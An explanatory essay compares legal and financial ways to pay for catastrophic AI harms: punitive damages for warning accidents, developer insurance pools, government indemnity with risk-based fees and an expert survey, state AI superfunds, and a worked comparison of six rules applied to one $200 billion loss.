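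Existing law is an obstacle to such awards. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil found no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the US Constitution also limits the size of awards. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 200 times the compensation. The Court has let juries consider harm that a defendant might have caused, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it limited this to potential harm to the plaintiff, and nearly all the risk in Weil's cases falls on other people.

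### Can a jury estimate the risk?

The award depends on the probability of the disaster, which nobody knows. If the jury put it at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil called this a "formidable epistemic challenge", but added that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk. He told Filan that juries would hear from experts on both sides and would not need to be precise, as long as their mistakes were not biased in one direction.

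That defense works less well for a company with limited assets, because bankruptcy limits what the company pays when awards are too high but does nothing to correct awards that are too low. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, but juries award nothing in nine cases out of ten and $100 billion in the tenth. The average award is correct, but a developer with $20 billion would pay only $20 billion in the tenth case, for an average of $2 billion.

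A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one that increases damages with the number of warning signs, from a set list, that were present in the accident. Weil considers this formula arbitrary and doubts that it would limit juries much, since they would still have to decide, for example, whether a system was "self-improving". He accepts that a legislature could enact a better formula if researchers found one whose inputs were easier to estimate.

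### Would firms prevent only the warning accidents?

A developer could also reduce its punitive damages without making a disaster any less likely. Suppose it can spend $20 million to train its model out of the specific behavior that causes the small accident. The chance of that accident falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $1 billion to $100 million. The chance of the disaster is still 1 in 10,000, and society has lost a useful warning. The court could restore the incentive by raising the award to $100 billion, but few developers could pay that.

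Weil acknowledges this problem and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Better protection against model theft might qualify, because it helps against minor and major crimes alike, but a narrow fix for one kind of bad answer would not. This rule would stop courts from rewarding the wrong precautions, but juries would have to estimate another uncertain quantity. If no small accident met this test, the developer would never pay for the larger risk. Weil accepts that governments may then need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

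### Rules and inspection before release

Ramakrishnan goes further and argues that liability can make some dangers worse. Society relies on developers to discover what their models can do, because those companies have most of the experts and the best information. But anything a developer discovers may help a plaintiff, which could discourage developers from testing. Weil's proposal could strengthen this effect, since a test showing a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would support a much larger award than no test would. A court could award damages for risks the developer should have known about, but those risks would be harder to prove without the developer's own tests.

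Liability can even give developers an incentive to publish a model's weights, which is riskier than running the model on their own service. A developer that runs the model itself keeps records that could show a criminal used it to plan an attack. If the developer publishes the weights, criminals can use the model without leaving such records, and victims may be unable to prove which model was involved. The Future of Life Institute's five-year rule does not remove this incentive, because victims would still have to link the harm to the published model. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law handles this problem somewhat better than strict liability, since a jury could hold the choice to publish against the developer.

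A developer that has already caused one disaster may have little to lose from another. Suppose it has $200 billion and expects to owe $300 billion when the trial ends. If it waits, its shareholders will be left with nothing. If it rushes out a new model, it might have a 20 percent chance of earning $150 billion, which would let it pay the victims in full and keep $50 billion. If the model caused a second disaster instead, the shareholders would lose nothing more. A regulator with the power to stop the release could do so before the trial ended.

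Legislatures could correct some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to look for harm, fail to disclose it, or do not hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if their company had hired no independent evaluators or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. Directors could not pay for the catastrophe, but personal liability would give them a strong reason to hire evaluators. Ramakrishnan still doubts that these changes would be enough. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 they were appearing, and Ramakrishnan wanted the law to empower independent experts or officials to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

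Weil's main objection is that regulators do not know which precautions would make a model safe. They might require useless ones and miss the ones that matter, whereas liability leaves the choice to the companies with the most expertise. Liability also does not require society to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, as Weil argued in a debate published by LawAI. Regulators' lack of knowledge is a good reason not to let compliance with rules excuse a developer from paying damages, and Weil would support some rules on that condition. It is a weaker objection to inspection, because a regulator who does not know how to fix a model can still require the developer to test it for dangerous capabilities, show the results to outsiders and delay its release if it fails.

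Nuclear law combines inspection with liability. An operator needs a license to run a reactor. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission feared that operators could not afford to clean up their own sites, so it began requiring them to carry insurance for that work, now at least $1.06 billion. A legislature that kept AI liability on the developer alone would need a similar regulator even more, because hosts and lenders would have less financial reason to check whether the developer's models were safe.

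## Industry pools and the state as last payer

Owners of US reactors must help pay for a serious accident at any other owner's plant. Friedman's 2025 proposal, called shared residual liability, would place a similar duty on frontier developers. The developer that causes a catastrophe would pay until it has nothing left, and its competitors would pay the rest. Other proposals make the government the last payer, or let it bill AI companies for what a disaster costs the public.

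### How shared residual liability would work

A court would first have to hold a developer liable under ordinary law. The proposal works with either negligence or strict liability, but if courts seldom held developers liable, their competitors would face little risk of having to pay. The liable developer would pay from its insurance and its own assets. If those ran out, the other frontier developers would share the remaining damages according to a formula that estimates how risky each company is. Friedman suggests basing the formula on computing power, revenue from AI products and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

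If a developer with $200 billion owed $500 billion, its competitors would have to pay the remaining $300 billion. Three competitors with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20 would owe $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion.

Friedman borrows from two existing systems. When a US insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its customers' claims and collects the money from the remaining insurers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects bank deposits and charges each bank using a formula that combines several measures of risk. The FDIC collects money before banks fail, whereas Friedman's pool, like most guaranty funds, would collect afterwards.

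### Whether members of a pool watch each other

Friedman expects developers to monitor each other because each would help pay for the others' disasters, but offers no data on whether members of such pools do this. Deposit insurance is weak evidence that they do, because government examiners inspect the banks. Guaranty funds may not encourage much monitoring either, since many states let insurers recover what they pay through lower taxes or higher premiums.

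*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers. It cites Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which US nuclear plant owners set up to insure each other, as critical to that industry's self-regulation, and argues that mutuals have the best record of combining effective oversight with lasting financial protection. But the nuclear insurer mainly covers damage to its members' own plants. Many of its members also serve different regions, so they lose little by showing each other their safety procedures, whereas a frontier developer could lose customers if a competitor learned how it trained its models.

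Friedman notes that many of the largest US law firms also insure each other through mutuals, although they compete for clients. This shows that competitors can share a risk, but not that they make each other more careful.

A member's reason to monitor also depends on its share of the pool's losses. Suppose a developer that can pay $200 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The other members would cover the remaining $800 billion, so their expected loss is $800 million a year, and a member with a quarter share would expect to lose $200 million. If inspections halved the risk, that member would save $100 million a year, while the whole pool would save $400 million. Each member would therefore prefer that the others pay for the inspections. A jointly funded inspector would avoid this problem and could keep each developer's secrets from its competitors.

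### Moral hazard and collusion

Like the insurance Weil proposes, the pool would pay only after the responsible developer had exhausted its assets, so it would add little moral hazard. For the same reason, it would not directly give that developer more incentive to be careful, and any added care would have to come from pressure by its competitors.

The formula itself puts little pressure on developers to be careful. Computing power, parameters and revenue mostly measure a company's size, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share. Even a lower risk score would reduce only the developer's payments for other companies' disasters. The formula would reward care more directly if it included the results of outside safety audits.

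Friedman worries that bankrupting a developer could sometimes increase the danger, for example if it was close to a safety breakthrough or if a less careful company bought its models. The pool could instead start paying before the developer goes bankrupt, either above a fixed sum, above a percentage of what the developer could afford, or when an official decided. That would bring back moral hazard. If competitors paid everything above $50 billion, a developer with $200 billion would pay only a quarter of a $200 billion loss that it would otherwise have paid in full. Friedman suggests treating the competitors' payments as loans to the developer and denying it government grants.

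If developers shared liability, they might agree on safety practices and outside audits, and share safety tools. Friedman thinks US competition law would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Such an exemption could also protect harmful agreements. For example, if all the leading developers agreed to test every new model for six months, they would reduce the pressure to rush, but they could also save money on new models and keep prices high. A legislature could limit the exemption to agreements that developers publish and a regulator approves.

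### Losses that sink the pool, and developers outside it

If Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all belonged to the pool, it could draw on much of the same money as a law that made cloud hosts liable, but Nvidia and TSMC would owe nothing.

Even this pool could fail. If Anthropic caused a $10 trillion disaster and paid $203 billion, the others would owe $9.8 trillion. That is about three-quarters of the combined value of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI in November 2026, and the disaster would probably have lowered their share prices. Smaller losses could also spread through the pool. In the earlier example, if the competitor that owed $90 billion had only $20 billion, the other two would have to pay another $70 billion. A limit on each member's payment would stop one bankruptcy from causing the next, but victims would not be compensated for the rest of their losses. Even the FDIC's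 pool is backed by a $100 billion line of credit from the US Treasury.

Developers abroad would be harder to include in a pool. The United States could make membership a condition of selling AI services to Americans, but that would not reach a foreign company that published its model for free and had no US assets. Tran notes that the law is unsettled even in simple cases. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear but the American developer's is not. Tran also expects rivalry between countries to make a binding international agreement difficult. Without one, a US pool would either leave victims of a foreign model unpaid or charge American developers for harm caused by a company they could not monitor.

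### Trout's government indemnity

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government take over developers' liability for disasters too large to insure and charge them for it in advance. Developers would pay a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size, measured in effective compute (the number of operations adjusted for improvements in training methods). An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate its probability.

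The US government once charged nuclear operators for a similar indemnity. The fee was a fixed rate multiplied by the plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower it by being more careful. Trout instead wants a fee based on risk.

Governments can hardly avoid some of this risk, because they usually help victims and rescue vital industries after a disaster. An explicit promise to pay lets them charge fees and require safety measures beforehand. Trout and colleagues add that a promise can keep private insurers in the market. After September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted construction until the government intervened. But the government's terrorism insurance program charged nothing in advance, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it created moral hazard.

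*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares several ways to cover AI losses and finds that a government backstop could absorb the largest ones. But a backstop has the weakest near-term political prospects of these options, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one.

### How the survey would reward honest answers

Developers know their own models best, so Trout would include them in the survey along with independent experts. But a survey normally rewards good forecasts by checking them against what happened, and nobody can wait for a catastrophe to do that. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, which compares the answers with each other instead. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores

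ln(actual share ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. An answer therefore earns more when it is more common than the experts expected. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the survey asks whether the risk from a new model is high or low, and experts initially consider the two equally likely. They agree that 60 percent of experts will have seen warning signs if the risk is high, and 20 percent if it is low. An expert who has seen the signs puts the chance of high risk at 75 percent and expects half of the experts to answer "high". An expert who has not seen them puts the chance at 33 percent and expects a third to answer "high".

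If the risk is high and everyone answers honestly, 60 percent answer "high", compared with an average prediction of 42.5 percent. That answer scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.425), or 0.34. The table gives the other scores and the average score each kind of expert would expect.

| Answer | Score if risk is high | Score if risk is low | Average expected by an expert who saw signs | Average expected by an expert who saw none |
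|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| "Low" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert do best by answering honestly. Experts who have seen warning signs take this as evidence that others have seen them too, so they expect a larger share of "high" answers than the average prediction.

The rule rewards honest answers, which can still be wrong if every expert relies on the same misleading safety test. The rule also works only if experts expect most of the others to be honest, so Trout would make sure that most respondents were independent of the developers. Trout would also fine anyone who colluded, pay whistleblowers, and ban participants from polling experts just before the survey. Studies so far support the method, but Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing.

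Developers have a reason to lie in the survey because their answers affect their fees. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, 100 respondents each put its probability at 0.1 percent, and the average sets the fee at $1 billion. A developer that answered zero would save $10 million. Whoever runs the survey would have to pay the developer more than that for an honest answer, or leave its answer out when calculating its own fee. With its answer left out, the developer could exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees without raising its own.

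### Why a fee can work when nobody could collect damages

A developer has to pay the fee even if the disaster never happens, so the fee can influence the developer's decisions about a disaster so large that neither the company nor the government could compensate anyone. Trout compares the fee to a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm its activity is expected to do to others.

In the earlier example of a $10 trillion accident, a developer with $203 billion would not spend $1.8 billion on precautions that halve a 0.1 percent risk. If it had to pay a fee equal to the expected harm, the precautions would reduce the fee from $10 billion to $5 billion, so it would adopt them.

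This works only if the precautions lower that developer's fee. Trout recommends a fee based on effective compute, and one of the suggested survey questions covers any model trained with a given amount. A careful developer would pay the same as a careless one of equal size, so the survey would also need to cover each company's precautions. A $10 billion fee is about 60 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so if experts put the risk ten times too high, the fee could stop a training run that was worth its risk.

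Trout would spend part of the money on safety research that developers choose together. Under a formula called quadratic financing, the government adds more when more companies support a project. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to set the project's total funding. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. A company could get more government money by secretly splitting its contribution among several names, so Trout would add safeguards against fraud.

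### Frazier's AI Superfund and the climate rulings

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes that states bill AI companies after the damage. For example, a state could charge developers for the part of its recovery spending after a wave of cyberattacks that it could trace to their models. Frazier would also charge the large companies that caused the most unemployment by adopting AI, to help support workers and their communities. The fund would mainly recover public spending, so many injured people would still have to sue for their own losses.

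The model is a May 2024 Vermont law that applies the Superfund idea to climate change. It requires large fossil fuel companies to pay a share of the state's climate adaptation costs, based on the fuel they produced and refined from 1995 to 2024, according to VermontBiz's *Judge hears arguments in first court challenge to climate superfund law* (2026).

Frazier thinks the small number of leading developers could make the cost of AI harm easier to divide, but admits that it is a big assumption that the harm can be traced to them. Dividing the cost is harder for AI than for climate change. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a state can divide climate costs by tons emitted. But two chatbots with the same number of users can differ greatly in how much they help hackers. If a state divided the cost by number of users, a developer wouldn't reduce its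 share by making its chatbot refuse to help hackers.

New York's similar law, which would have collected $75 billion from fossil fuel companies over 25 years, has lost twice in court. On August 31, 2026, a federal judge ruled that states cannot impose this liability because federal law governs pollution that crosses state borders, and the Clean Air Act does not authorize an exception. Charging foreign producers would also interfere with US foreign policy, according to Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026). A second federal judge ruled against the law in September, as Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again* reported.

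A federal judge heard two lawsuits against Vermont's law in March 2026 but had not decided them when Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* covered the first New York ruling. The appeals court precedent used against New York also binds the Vermont court, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026). A US Supreme Court case, *Suncor v. Boulder County*, could end all such state efforts. Winters (2026) reported in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* that the justices would hear it in October and might not rule until spring 2027.

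These rulings rest on federal pollution law, and the United States has no general federal statute on AI liability, so they do not directly block a state AI fund. The reasoning about foreign policy could still apply if a state billed a Chinese developer for its activity worldwide. The New York judge who ruled in August did not decide the other constitutional objections, so it is still unclear whether a state may charge companies for conduct that was legal at the time. A federal fund that covered only future conduct would avoid most of these problems.

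### One $200 billion loss under six rules

The rules can be compared by applying each of them to the same disaster. The figures below assume that Anthropic causes a $200 billion loss and then fails, and that each of the other five rules adds one more payer to the developer. They also assume the following:

- A court holds Anthropic liable for the full $200 billion.
- Anthropic has $203 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its customers leave, so its business and models are worth nothing.
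- Its cloud hosts claim $200 billion for broken contracts. This is less than the $441 billion Anthropic must pay them, because they can rent some of the capacity to others.
- Victims and hosts rank equally. There are no other creditors, legal costs or delays.
- Any insurance policy is for $20 billion and pays only victims.
- Google owns 14 percent of Anthropic and Amazon 16 percent, and both pay in full. Victims collect half of what the other shareholders owe, as receivers of failed national banks did.
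- Cloud hosts, other developers and the government can each cover the whole shortfall.

The ownership figures come from Fortune (2026), which reported in June that Google held roughly 14 percent and estimated that Amazon's stake was in the mid-to-high teens. The November share sale has probably reduced both stakes slightly.

| Rule | Victims recover | Who bears what Anthropic does not pay | Whose behavior could change |
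|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | $101.5 billion | Victims, $98.5 billion | Anthropic, but only for losses it could pay |
| Plus insurance | $116 billion | Insurers, $20 billion; victims, $84 billion | Anthropic, if the premium depends on safety |
| Plus cloud hosts | $200 billion | Hosts, $98.5 billion | Hosts, and Anthropic if they can demand audits |
| Plus shareholders in proportion | $165.5 billion | Amazon, $15.8 billion; Google, $13.8 billion; other shareholders, $34.5 billion; victims, $34.5 billion | Large shareholders, and managers through the share price |
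| Plus developer pool | $200 billion | Other developers, $98.5 billion | Competitors, if they can inspect each other |
| Plus state backstop | $200 billion | Taxpayers, $98.5 billion minus any fees collected | Anthropic, if the fee depends on its precautions |

Anthropic has $203 billion in cash, enough to cover the whole $200 billion loss, but under the first rule the cloud hosts take half of that cash. If Congress put victims ahead of the hosts, victims would recover the full $200 billion and the hosts would receive $3 billion. Making the hosts liable would have the same result, because they would collect $101.5 billion from the bankruptcy and pay victims $98.5 billion. Changing the order of payment would therefore compensate victims of this loss just as well, without lawsuits over what the hosts did. After a $400 billion loss, changing the order would give victims only $203 billion, while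 liable hosts could be made to cover the rest.

The results depend heavily on whether Anthropic keeps its customers. If it does, it can pay the victims from its cash and the hosts from future revenue, and victims recover everything under all six rules. At the other extreme, if the developer had only $5 billion and no other creditors, the remaining $195 billion would have to come from hosts, other developers, the government or shareholders. Collecting even half of that from shareholders would be difficult if the company had been worth only $20 billion before the disaster.

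Some of the other developers are also less likely to be able to pay. Alphabet could pay much more easily than OpenAI. If the formula gave OpenAI a 30 percent share, OpenAI would owe $29.6 billion, almost three times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The government could borrow its share immediately, but a fee would take a very long time to repay it. If the annual risk of this disaster were 0.1 percent, the fair fee for covering the shortfall would be $98.5 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would cut Anthropic's fee by about $49 million a year, so the fee would encourage only fairly cheap precautions. A fee that also covered the harm Anthropic could pay for itself would encourage more care, but the company would then pay twice for the same risk unless the government took over that liability too.
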